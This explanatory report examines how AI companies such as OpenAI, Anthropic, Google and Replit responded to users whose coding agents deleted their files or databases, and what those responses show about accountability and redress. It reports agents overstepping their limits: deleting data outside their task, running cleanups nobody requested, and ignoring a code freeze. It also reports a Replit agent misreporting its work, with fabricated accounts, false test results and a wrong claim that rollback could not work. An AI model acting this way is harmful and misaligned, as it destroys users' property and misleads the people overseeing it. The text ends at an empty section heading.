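# How AI companies treat users harmed by their agents, and what this shows about accountability

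## Agents, the losses they cause and the companies involved

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as running commands, changing files or buying things. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent takes the steps itself, often many in a row, using the result of each to choose the next. Familiar examples are coding agents such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Antigravity. They work in folders on a programmer's own computer, and sometimes in cloud accounts the programmer has given them access to.

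Sometimes an agent destroys something its user owns, such as data. The user can often complain to more than one company. Law and contract determine part of what those companies owe. Beyond that, the companies choose whether to restore the data, pay for the loss, warn other users or explain what went wrong, and which users they do this for.

### How an agent comes to act on a computer

The model in an agent only produces text. An application treats some of that text as commands, runs them on the machine and returns the output to the model, which then produces the next command. How much damage an agent can do depends largely on which commands the application will run without asking for approval and what those commands can access.

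Permissions are the rules about which actions need the user's consent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those for listing a folder or displaying a file, without prompting the user. Users and their organisations configure the permissions. In "auto mode", a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The tool checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a ban always overrides a permission, according to the University of Vermont's guide to these settings. The tool makes this check inside its own process, before anything runs.

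A sandbox limits which files and systems an agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, and according to the Vermont guide, they apply whatever a command tries to do and extend to any other programs it starts. On Linux, for instance, Anthropic uses a small program called bubblewrap to restrict access to the file system. A permission check happens before a command runs and depends on what a person or classifier can tell about it in advance. A sandbox limits the command while it runs, which matters when a command that looked harmless turns out not to be.

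Another reason Anthropic added a sandbox is that users who must click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls "approval fatigue". But the built-in sandbox has gaps. It restricts only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments says it is not sufficient on its own for unattended runs. It also doesn't work directly on Windows, so Windows users have to install WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, or put the agent in a container or a virtual machine.

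In full-access mode, an agent runs on the user's machine without a sandbox and can delete anything the user's account can delete. People choose this mode because it is quick and because the sandbox's limits get in the way of real work. Claude Code has no built-in sandbox when run directly on Windows, so permissions are the only built-in barrier between the agent and the disk.

An agent's wrong command takes effect before anyone can catch it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer can do serious harm only after somebody believes it and acts on it. In the forum post *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a Cursor user described an agent that was trying to remove a single add-on folder. The quotation marks in its command were broken, so Windows began deleting from the top of the drive instead, and the command also skips the Recycle Bin. A reader would shrug off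 a punctuation error like this in a chatbot's answer, but here the user lost an installed program, games and other files.

### The loss of 48,000 files in September 2026

A case from late September 2026 shows how such a loss can happen even when the user has given sensible instructions. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar reported the story on 25 September in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and other outlets followed. The details below come from the developer's account.

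The project was software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair the copies, test the result and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went through without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies on which the agent tested its repairs.

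*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest description of what happened next. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would first delete the old mirror. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to other locations on the disk. These ones led to the developer's working files. The new script followed the junctions and deleted those files, leaving the junctions in place, whereas a safe script would have removed only the junctions.

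The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted, but the other 48,218 were the live project. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to realistically stop it by hand, and it had already finished when the agent messaged the developer. The message addressed him as Craig, told him to stop and read, and said that the agent had broken something.

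The deletion also affected the folder where Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, keeps its local history. InternetUA reports that it erased the stored file contents but left Git's index, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. The developer admitted to having no current copy in a remote repository.

A permission prompt might not have helped, because it would have shown the developer a script for deleting an old copy, which was the task at hand. They would have had to think of the junctions themselves to refuse it. A sandbox that let commands write only to the mirror should have stopped the script at the first junction, but it would not have helped if commands could also write to the live project. Antipov notes that Claude Code offered no built-in sandbox on that system unless the developer had set up WSL2.

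The coverage of this loss rests on one user's account. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* credits TechRadar, and InternetUA retells an article by Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*. Antipov says that there is no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss, and the Reddit post has since disappeared. The account is still plausible, because the numbers are consistent and junctions do behave this way. Other users have reported similar losses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, and users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 have also reported deletions. But other software can delete files too, and a user who finds a folder empty may blame the wrong program, so a company that receives such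 a complaint has to establish the cause before it can decide what it owes.

### Who is in the chain

Four parties can share responsibility for a loss caused by an agent. The model provider makes the AI model and sells access to it. The tool maker builds the application that turns the model into an agent. The host is the cloud company that stores the data or runs the systems on which the agent acts. The user sets the task. Each controls something that could have prevented the loss, and each can blame another party.

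| Party | What it controls | What it can say after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model behaves | The tool ran the command, and the user allowed it |
| Tool maker | Which commands run, when the tool asks, whether there is a sandbox | The model chose the command, and the user picked the settings |
| Host | Storage, deletion rules, cloud backups | The command arrived with valid credentials |
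| User | The task, the permissions, their own backups | The companies sold an agent that was supposed to be able to do this |

None of these replies is absurd, which is what makes the problem hard.

One company may hold several of these positions. In the 48,000-file case, Anthropic made both the model and the tool, and the files were on the developer's own disk, so the only parties involved were Anthropic and the developer. Anthropic had little need to blame anyone, because other users blamed the developer first. The Reddit post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. According to a bot that summarised them, the clear verdict was that the developer had ignored basic good practice and should have pushed the project to a remote repository before using an agent on it. That is sound advice, but it doesn't settle whether a tool maker should release an agent that writes its own deletion scripts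 on a system where its sandbox does not run.

A complaint to the tool maker reaches only one of the companies involved. On Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe reported that the agent in Antigravity had deleted an entire web application directory. A reply from the tool maker's side apologised, said the matter had gone to internal teams for investigation, asked for a bug report through the in-app feedback tool and advised always using Git. Where a tool runs another company's model, a user who thinks the model was at fault has to complain separately to the model provider. If the agent holds cloud credentials, the hosting company is involved too. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, about an agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds, warns that an agent with the keys to a cloud account can also delete the backups.

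*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies such chains across the AI industry, from chip makers and data suppliers down to consumers. It describes how the company closest to the customer blames a change in the upstream model, while the model provider blames the way that company built the model into a product. The paper calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which a harmed person may go from one support channel to the next and get nothing. Companies share few standards for record-keeping, so an outsider often cannot show where the failure began. The paper adds that large model providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility and leave everyone further down the chain to absorb the risk.

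Hopkins and colleagues think a single company that makes every part of a system is only partly easier to deal with. Such a company can see the whole system, so it can repair it more readily. But it also has little incentive to admit fault or pay, and it can still blame the customer's use of the product. Their evidence for this is an invented case about hospital software rather than observed conduct, so the claim is best taken as a prediction about incentives.

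### What a company might owe

After a loss, a company may have any of four duties to the people affected. Remediation means restoring what the user lost or repairing the damage. Compensation means giving money or credit for what is not restored. Disclosure means telling users, the public or a regulator about a known danger or a harmful event. The fourth duty is to publish the cause, usually in a post-mortem, which is a written account of what happened, why, who was affected and what will change.

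Hopkins and colleagues sort responses to harm somewhat differently. Recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it to try to return the person to their earlier state, reparation compensates for it, and prevention stops it from happening. Repair and reparation correspond closely to remediation and compensation. Hopkins and colleagues treat recognition of a harm as a precondition of redress and leave it out of the typology, so disclosure and publication have no category of their own. In practice, disclosure and publication serve prevention, since a warning about junctions protects the next Windows user but doesn't help the developer who has already lost the files.

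On their account, redress depends on two conditions. It must be achievable (technically, physically and legally possible), and the parties must agree to it or be compelled. In the September case, recourse was no longer achievable after 103 seconds, and repair was doubtful at best because the local history was gone and there was no current remote copy. Reparation and prevention remained achievable, but the second condition is still an obstacle to both, since a company has to agree to pay or to change its product, or someone has to compel it to.

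A duty can come from five sources, which differ in who can enforce it. A contract, which for most users is the terms they accept when they sign up, binds both sides and may provide remedies, but the company writes it and may use it to cap what it will pay. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it may apply whatever the contract says. Tort law lets people sue over wrongs, especially harm caused by carelessness, without having a contract. How far statutes and tort law cover lost data is a difficult legal question. A public promise is a company's statement, in a policy or an executive's post, that it will do something. A court or regulator will sometimes enforce such a promise, but often the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. Ethics gives a company reasons to act even when nobody can enforce the duty.

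The same act can rest on any of these grounds, but the ground affects what later users can demand. Suppose a company restores one user's files because its contract requires it, and another's because a senior employee read the complaint and felt bad. The next user in the same position can insist on restoration if the contract requires it, but otherwise can only hope that an employee sympathizes.

### Accountability and kindness

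Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday use of the word, which is loose and often complimentary. Bovens, a professor of public administration, was writing about European public bodies, but his definition fits companies just as well.

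A forum in this sense is any person or body the actor must answer to, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or even a journalist. An internet forum does not automatically qualify, because the explanation has to go to a specific audience and the actor has to feel obliged to give it. Commenters in the Reddit thread about the 48,000 files passed plenty of judgement, mostly on the developer, but a thread of that kind does not oblige the company to reply.

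Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be formal, such as fines or court-ordered remedies, or informal, such as damage to a reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints), for example, often has no power to punish but can still be very effective in getting people redress.

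This separates accountability from responsibility, liability and responsiveness, which people easily confuse with it. Responsibility concerns who caused the harm or whose job it was to prevent it, and a company can be responsible for a loss without anyone being able to question the company about it. Liability is a legal obligation to make good a loss, usually by paying. It is one of the consequences a company may face, but a company can settle a claim without explaining anything. Responsiveness is attention to what people need, and Bovens says that it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. His later *Two Concepts of Accountability* helps to explain why people confuse responsiveness with accountability. It distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call the organisation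 to account.

In the thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, on Cursor's forum, a user who had lost the contents of a drive received an apology, an acknowledgement that the situation was "genuinely stressful", and advice to stop writing to the disk, try a recovery program and look in the OneDrive recycle bin. This is responsiveness at its best, and such advice can save files. But responding well to a user doesn't make a company accountable. For the exchange to count as accountability in Bovens's sense, Cursor would have had to owe the user an explanation of why its agent could run the command, and someone would have needed the standing to reject a poor explanation and impose consequences.

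## How companies answered users who reported losses

Cursor replied on its forum with an apology and some advice, which is close to what people usually get when an AI system harms them. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed 1,060 incidents involving AI. Whoever had caused the harm made a public statement in 541 incidents (about half), and the people harmed received compensation in only 65 (6.13%).

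### What usually follows an AI incident

The incidents come from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of failures and controversies involving AI, which volunteers compile largely from news reports. Xiao and colleagues took every complete entry submitted before December 2024. Three researchers read the summaries and noted who did what after each incident. They found 671 incidents with a tangible result, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences, and built a list of ten kinds of response from a random sample of 200 of these. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to classify the whole collection according to that list.

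The ten responses serve four goals. Acknowledgment, which makes a harm visible through public outcry or a company statement, occurred in 54% of incidents. Attribution, which covers investigations and lawsuits, occurred in 47%. Reform, such as a change to the product or the law, occurred in 28%, and remedy in only 15%. The remedy figure overstates how often harmed people received compensation, because Xiao and colleagues count fines and other punishments as remedies, and a fine normally goes to the state. Punishments occurred in 114 incidents and compensation in 65.

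AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53. Some paid only after being sued. DoorDash, the delivery company, paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over its tipping practices, and a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational damage caused by autocomplete suggestions. Others paid without a court ruling. In either case, Xiao and colleagues observe, the people harmed often had little say in whether they got anything or how much.

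Xiao and colleagues checked the model's coding against their own on a sample of 200 incidents and found that the model identified the responses correctly 87% of the time. The count of 65 is approximate, because a 13% error rate is large relative to a category that covers 6% of cases. Coding errors are still unlikely to explain the whole gap between 65 and 541. The collection is also built from news reports, so it misses refunds that support desks approve without publicity.

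The study is also only loosely relevant to agents. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes, facial recognition or biased algorithms. None of the ten responses involves restoring what someone lost, which is the first thing a user with an erased drive wants, so the study gives a rough idea of how often companies talk and how often they pay, but not how often they repair the loss.

### The GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026

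OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The next day Matt Shumer, an AI investor who founded the start-up OthersideAI, wrote on X that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accidentally deleted "almost ALL" of his Mac's files. Shumer was running the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a high-autonomy setting called Ultra mode. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the loss happened during a cleanup task. A sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, got a path wrong and ran a command that would have erased his entire home directory. Shumer stopped it, but most of the files were already gone, and the command bypasses the Trash.

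Shumer wrote that he used the model that day only because OpenAI's team had asked him to test Ultra mode. InternetUA's *Видалив майже всі файли з комп’ютера відомого AI-підприємця* (2026), which quotes the post, adds that he had already given up on the model and preferred Fable, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. If so, he took the risk partly as a favour to OpenAI, which gave the company a reason other than his audience to care about his loss.

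The request does not account for all of the risk, though. As Shumer described it, the request concerned only Ultra mode, and he acknowledged running Codex in full-access mode, a separate setting.

People viewed Shumer's post 4.5 million times. Two days after the loss, InternetUA reported that OpenAI had not officially commented and that Shumer was using agents to try to reconstruct the files. OpenAI also did not answer the technology site Gizmodo before the site published its story. However, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by 15 July Shumer had said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had contacted him and offered help.

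Brockman's response is a straightforward example of executive outreach, but it is much less clear how much it helped Shumer. OpenAI could not restore the files from its own servers because they were erased from a personal disk, so Brockman's help could have meant anything from recovery specialists to a sympathetic conversation. It is unknown whether Shumer got the files back or whether OpenAI paid him anything.

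Two other developers complained about the same model within days. On 13 July Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his entire production database, the live data behind his product. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* reports that Lemos had asked for seed data, made-up records for trying out a program on his own machine. The agent also ran the project's tests, then cleaned up by emptying the table of users and every table that depended on it. The address the project listed for its test database led to the live one. The fault was at least partly in the project, since a colleague running the same tests with the same settings could have caused the same loss, but the agent had run them without being asked to.

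Joey Kudish's complaint was milder. The model finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish used his backups to recover and wrote that Sol needed to be "toned down".

The only executive outreach Ticong reports was to Shumer. This is weak evidence that nobody at OpenAI wrote to Lemos or Kudish, since any private messages to them may not have been made public. Kudish also needed little help.

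All three received the same public explanation as every other Codex user. On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, posted that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. He wrote that this most commonly happened in full-access mode, when the model tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the home directory instead, which he called "an honest mistake" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI said that such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even without a sandbox. It promised extra safeguards, documentation that would steer users towards safer settings, and a post-mortem within days, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

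That is a fairly good public response for one week. It confirmed that the deletions were real, which mattered because until then the evidence was mostly users' posts. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, had cautioned that a few such claims, even one as persuasive as Shumer's, could not prove statistically that the model alone was to blame. (OpenAI's own pre-release document on the model had warned of destructive actions, so the claims were hardly far-fetched.)

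OpenAI's explanation closely matches Shumer's account and could well cover Kudish's, but it doesn't cover Lemos's. In his case, the agent emptied a database through a misdirected address, and the home directory played no part. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* gives Sottiaux's finding as "almost always", but he wrote "most commonly", which allows for other causes. Lemos couldn't tell from the explanation what OpenAI thought had happened to his data, or whether the company thought it was at all at fault.

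### The forum thread that began in March

Four months before Shumer's post, Codex users on Windows had begun to report similar losses on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user who started it was using an earlier model, GPT-5.4. They had added one project folder to the app and turned on full-access mode so that the agent could work freely inside that folder. They expected the agent to stay there, a natural assumption when the app asks for a folder, but in full-access mode the folder is only where the agent starts. The agent deleted about 370 GB, including most of the user's personal files, installed programs, games and other projects.

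The user spent about 80 euros on an external drive and started a recovery program, which estimated that it would need to run continuously for 18 days. In their post, they asked OpenAI to investigate, check that the agent was actually confined to its folder, add stronger limits and warn people about full-access mode. They also asked the company to consider compensating them for the expense and the lost time.

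A second user had told Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project. They noticed the problem only when errors appeared for system files the agent had no permission to delete. They estimated that they lost 700 GB, covering years of personal history and possibly college work. They called the loss partly their own fault and advised others not to ask Codex for mass deletions.

OpenAI replied early in the thread, apparently within a day or two, in a message signed "Tej". It apologised and asked whether the deletion commands had needed approval, what the user had asked for just before, where the project folder was and whether there were any logs. An engineer would need to know all of this, and the reply did not blame the users.

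The first user had little left to send. They replied that they had already emailed support a timeline, photographs and receipts in answer to questions from an AI support agent. The deletion had removed the app's chat history and possibly its logs, so OpenAI's product had probably destroyed the evidence the company was requesting.

On 7 March, an Australian user lost months of professional work, including trading software that they described as a primary source of income, and Windows barely functioned afterwards. They sent OpenAI's legal department a formal claim for full compensation under Australian consumer law. They separately asked the company to preserve and hand over the session logs on its servers. Because the model runs on OpenAI's computers, the company may still have a record of the commands after the user's own copy is gone.

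As more reports came in, a second reply signed "Tej" acknowledged that several people were describing similar behaviour, said the thread would be escalated "so the team can take a closer look", and asked again for logs. Later, another message from OpenAI said the team knew about the problem and was working to improve Codex on Windows. It told users to remain cautious with full-access mode.

OpenAI responded to these users and recognised a pattern, when it could have treated each loss as one person's carelessness. But none of the three messages mentions money, explains what had happened on any user's machine or gives a date by which users would hear back. The outcomes of the first user's request and the Australian claim are unknown. If OpenAI settled either matter, the agreement may well have been confidential.

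The messages also don't include advice on recovering files, which Cursor's forum staff gave the user whose drive was emptied. In the OpenAI thread, that advice came from another user, who said they were not a professional. After complaining that nobody had posted a protocol for saving deleted data, they wrote a short one: stop writing to the drive, take it out of the computer if possible, and read it from a second machine.

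Several users doubted that a person was reading what they wrote. The one who had lost 700 GB, a paying subscriber since 2023, complained that "its always an AI that replies to these massively critical issues". The user who started the thread asked for a response from "the actual OpenAI team". Another said the support chat had stopped answering after about five exchanges. This user also asked why OpenAI wasn't addressing the problem in the thread, although the company had already posted there.

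An AI support agent can collect a timeline and receipts as well as a person can, and probably faster. But someone who has lost years of files also wants to know that the complaint has reached a person who can make a decision about it. An automated reply gives no sign of that, and a first name at the end of a forum post gives only slightly more.

Users were still posting in the thread in September 2026. Later posts describe another 700 GB lost after a request to move a cache from one drive to another, and 1.5 TB lost with GPT-5.6 Sol. The user who lost the 1.5 TB had thought the problem was new and "had no idea this had been going on for so long", although users had been reporting it on OpenAI's own forum for six months.

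Another user wrote that the deletions had spread to a phone and to colleagues' devices, and added, "I don't know who to contact or what to do." This is plausible, because cloud folders copy a deletion to every device that shares them.

Some reports don't fit the explanation about full-access mode. Early in the thread, one user said that the agent had been running under default permissions and that a sandbox error had appeared just before the files disappeared. In September, another user described a friend's Mac whose Documents folder emptied on the day Codex was first installed. The sandbox was on, the app was set to ask for approval, and the session log contained no command to delete the folder. The Trash had changed five seconds before the app created its own folder and started the first session, which suggests that the app's setup or something unrelated to Codex emptied the folder, rather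 than the agent. The user offered to share the full log privately with OpenAI's staff.

In a separate post on the forum, a Windows user who lost much of a system drive on 12 August asked for this kind of investigation. They did not claim to know the cause, because the visible task history was mainly about a plugin for a drawing program and they had not found the command that deleted the files. They wanted OpenAI to find out which session had started the deletion, exactly which command had run, whether it had needed approval and why it had reached files outside the project. They also asked for a private channel to send their records.

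These requests show that the forum fell far short of accountability in Bovens's sense. The company asked most of the questions, and users supplied timelines, receipts and their own theories of the cause.

On Google's forum, the Antigravity user who had lost a web application directory was similarly asked to file a bug report. A bug report is a sensible way to get a fault fixed, and it helps the company, but a user who files one has not yet made a claim for the loss.

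### Replit's answer to Jason Lemkin

A year before the GPT-5.6 deletions, Replit handled a similar complaint differently. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's agent. iHeart's *AI Deletes Developer's Database, Says It "Panicked"* (2025) reports that Lemkin had set a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and given eleven warnings. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and companies. It also created 4,000 fake user accounts and produced false test results.

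The agent that had deleted Lemkin's data also gave him his first answer about recovering it. It told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). The wrong answer might have done more lasting damage than the deletion, since a more trusting user would have stopped trying to recover the data. Companies therefore have a good reason not to let the product that harmed a user give the first reply.

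Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then replied publicly on X. He acknowledged that the agent had deleted data from the production database and said Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback system. He said the company was also developing a "planning-only" mode, in which users could discuss a project with the agent without risk to the live code.

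iHeart adds that Masad apologised and "issued refunds". The report is brief and gives no amount. A refund in the ordinary sense returns what the customer paid for the service, so it would not have put any price on Lemkin's lost time or on the damage. Even so, among the users who complained to Replit, OpenAI and Google in these cases, Lemkin is the only one reported to have received money.

Masad's list of changes points to part of the cause. Replit had to separate development databases from live ones, so the agent had presumably been doing experimental work where it could reach real data. Besides listing fixes, a post-mortem would have to explain why no technical control enforced the code freeze and whether other customers had lost data in the same way. It is unclear whether Replit ever published one.

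Replit was in a better position than OpenAI to respond well. Its agent had deleted data from a database with a rollback function, so the data could be restored, and the company could change the database service as well as the agent. OpenAI could change Codex, but it had no copy of Shumer's home directory. Hopkins and colleagues predicted that a company in control of the whole system would have little incentive to admit fault. Masad admitted fault anyway, though under heavy public attention.

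When several companies are involved, only one may respond. After an agent wiped the database of the start-up PocketOS, the hosting company's chief executive restored the data, but neither Anthropic, which provided the model, nor Cursor, which made the tool, issued a public statement, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*.

### The answers side by side

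| User | Channel | First human reply | Help offered | Money | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Shumer (OpenAI, July 2026) | Post on X, 4.5 million views | Greg Brockman, president, by 15 July | Yes, but of an unknown kind | None reported | Sottiaux's public post, which fits the case |
| Bruno Lemos (OpenAI, July 2026) | Post on X | None reported | None reported | None reported | The same post, which does not fit the case |
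| Joey Kudish (OpenAI, July 2026) | Post on X | None reported | None reported; he had backups | None reported | The same post, which may fit the case |
| Codex users on Windows (OpenAI, from March 2026) | Company forum, support email, one legal claim | Forum replies signed "Tej" | Escalation and requests for logs | Requested; no payment reported | No finding on any user's loss in the staff replies |
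| Antigravity user (Google) | Company forum | Forum reply from the tool maker's side | Referral to internal teams, advice to use Git | None reported | None reported |
| Jason Lemkin (Replit, July 2025) | Public complaint | Amjad Masad, chief executive | Product changes; he had recovered the data himself | Refund, according to iHeart | Masad's public post on the failure and the fixes |

The money column is much as Xiao and colleagues' work would suggest. All three companies acknowledged a problem, OpenAI and Replit announced changes to their products, and one user reportedly got a refund. The other columns vary more, mainly in who replied. Company leaders replied to Shumer and Lemkin, while the forum users heard from someone who could pass the matter on.

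OpenAI was no quicker to respond to Shumer than to the forum users, who seem to have had their first reply within a day or two. Shumer's post had been up for two days without an official comment. But the public explanation came faster in July, when Sottiaux posted a likely cause and a list of planned changes six days after Shumer's loss. In March, the first forum user had asked for some of the same changes, including clearer warnings about full-access mode, and the staff replies in that thread advised caution and made a general promise of improvement.

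OpenAI may have acted in July because a well-known investor had complained, but the sequence of events also fits other explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol was a new flagship model, and several people reported deletions within days of its release, which would get an engineering team's attention whoever they were. The error may also have been easier to find, since Shumer had a screenshot of the command that did the damage, whereas the first forum user had lost the chat history and perhaps the logs. The March reports may not have had a single cause, since they involved at least two models and more than one permission setting.

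It is also hard to tell whether Brockman contacted Shumer because of his prominence. If OpenAI had asked Shumer to try Ultra mode, Brockman may have been responding to a tester the company had put at risk, as any decent manager would for an unknown tester. Lemos, a less prominent developer who complained about the same model in the same week, would be a better comparison, but his loss involved his own project's settings, so OpenAI may have seen it as a different problem.

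The money column is the least reliable because it records only what somebody made public. A company that pays a harmed user has good reason to ask them to keep the payment secret, since publicly known payments encourage other claims. OpenAI could have compensated the Australian user in full and given Shumer only a phone call, and the table would look the same.

The public cases are also a biased sample, because users post when they are angry or when support has failed them. Those who got a refund and useful help have no reason to post, and those who gave up on the support chatbot are missing too. Including the first group would make the companies look better and including the second would make them look worse, but only the companies' own support records could show which group is larger.

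## Why well-known users get more attention

Whatever Greg Brockman's reason for contacting Matt Shumer, companies have an incentive to answer well-known users first. The harm a complaint does to a company's reputation depends much more on how many people read it than on how much the user lost. Millions of people saw Shumer's post, whereas the Codex user who lost 1.5 TB wrote in a forum thread read mainly by people with the same problem. If OpenAI cared only about limiting the damage to itself, it would contact Shumer first, however much the forum user had lost.

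### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called "exit", or by complaining, which he called "voice". He defined voice as any attempt "to change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs" (quoted in Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, 2017). Parents who dislike their child's school, for example, can move the child or complain to the principal.

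When a user leaves quietly, as most who choose exit do, the company loses one customer's payments and may never learn why. A user who chooses voice tells the company what went wrong, and if the complaint is on a public site, other people can read it too.

Hirschman was unsure how leaving and complaining interact. Customers who can easily leave have less reason to complain, but a company also has less reason to listen to customers who can't leave. Gans and colleagues tried to settle this with a formal model. In the model, a customer who gets worse quality than expected can complain, which takes some effort, and the company can offer a concession before the customer decides whether to stay. If they deal with each other only once, the company gains nothing from a concession, so it offers none and the customer doesn't bother to complain. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, the customer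 can threaten to leave, and the company will make a concession as long as it costs less than the profit it expects from keeping the customer.

The model predicts more complaints, and more answers, where companies have less competition. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017), the team's Digitopoly blog post about the paper, explains that a company with market power earns more from each customer and so loses more when one leaves. The published paper, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), reports that complaints about US airlines rise when service gets worse, and rise more where the airline runs a large share of the flights.

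This is discouraging for ordinary users of coding agents. Several companies sell these agents, and Shumer preferred a competitor's AI model. In the model, such competition lowers what a company earns from each subscriber, so the company has less incentive to make concessions to any one of them. But the model doesn't account for a well-known user's audience. A well-known user who leaves may persuade others to leave too, so the company could lose far more than one subscription.

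### How airlines chose whom to answer

Airlines are a good place to look for this effect because many of their customers complain on Twitter (now X), where outsiders can see both the complaint and the reply. For *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (2018), Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann collected more than three million tweets sent to seven large US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015. A program that searched for typical phrases flagged 173,662 of them as new complaints. The researchers checked 8,700 of these by hand and found that about 85% were complaints.

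The airlines answered 46% of the complaints, ranging from 36% at Southwest to 57% at American. Gunarathne and colleagues then compared customers with different numbers of followers, holding constant the airline, the day of the week, the subject of the complaint and how many other complaints had just come in. Customers with more followers were more likely to get a reply. The paper reports that the odds rose by 5.5% each time the number of followers grew about 2.7-fold (one unit on a logarithmic scale). This figure is probably too low, because it treats a coefficient from a probit model as if it came from a logistic regression, a different type of statistical model. The logistic regression that the paper includes as a check gives about 9%. At that rate, if a customer with 50 followers had a 40% chance of a reply, one with 50,000 would have about a 55% chance.

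Customers with more followers also got faster replies, though a finer breakdown shows this only above roughly 600 followers. The chance of getting a reply at all rose most steeply with follower count among people with fewer than 52 followers. Fear of bad publicity can hardly explain why an airline would favor someone with 40 followers over someone with four, so staff may distrust accounts that look empty.

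Gunarathne and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the preference. The airline may have a policy of answering influential people first. It may have no such policy but punish staff when a complaint goes viral, which teaches them to look at follower counts. Or staff may think better of popular people. In the last two cases, a company could favour well-known users without anyone having decided that it should.

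The researchers also found that when a customer named a partner company as well, such as the in-flight wifi provider, the odds of a reply from the airline fell by 14%. They attribute this to the bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when somebody else could. Someone whose data an agent has deleted often has good reason to name the model provider, the tool maker and the host in one post, and may get fewer replies as a result.

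Getting a reply also often didn't help. The researchers contacted 2,500 customers who had each received at least two replies, and 559 answered. The airline had apologised to 74% of them, but only 11% said it had solved their problem, and 53% felt worse after the exchange than before. Customers with more followers were more likely to feel better afterwards. *What Drives Successful Complaint Resolutions on Social Media* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2017), an earlier study of one large airline, also found that customers with more followers were more likely to be satisfied. But they may have been pleased with the attention alone, whether or not they were compensated.

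Gans and colleagues found a different pattern in almost 3.5 million tweets to or about six of the same airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. The airlines replied to 21.4% of these, a lower share partly because many weren't addressed to the airline. Customers who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme had about 30% higher odds of a reply, and the odds were similarly higher for customers from cities where the airline ran between 30% and 50% of the flights. Follower counts had no consistent effect. People in the upper half by follower count were mostly slightly less likely to get a reply than those in the bottom quarter, but the top 1% had about 14% higher odds. Gans and colleagues conclude that the airlines were answering their most valuable customers rather than those who could embarrass them most.

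Some of the disagreement may come from what each team controlled for. Gunarathne and colleagues adjusted for how often a customer tweeted, and frequent tweeters got fewer replies. Frequent tweeters probably also tend to have more followers, in which case a study that didn't adjust for tweet frequency would understate the advantage of having followers. But Gunarathne and colleagues had no data on what each customer was worth to the airline, although a survey they ran found no sign that influential customers spent more. The studies agree that people with very large followings, the relevant comparison for Shumer, get more replies. The advantage is moderate, and being a valuable customer seems to help at least as much.

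### Meta's list of protected users

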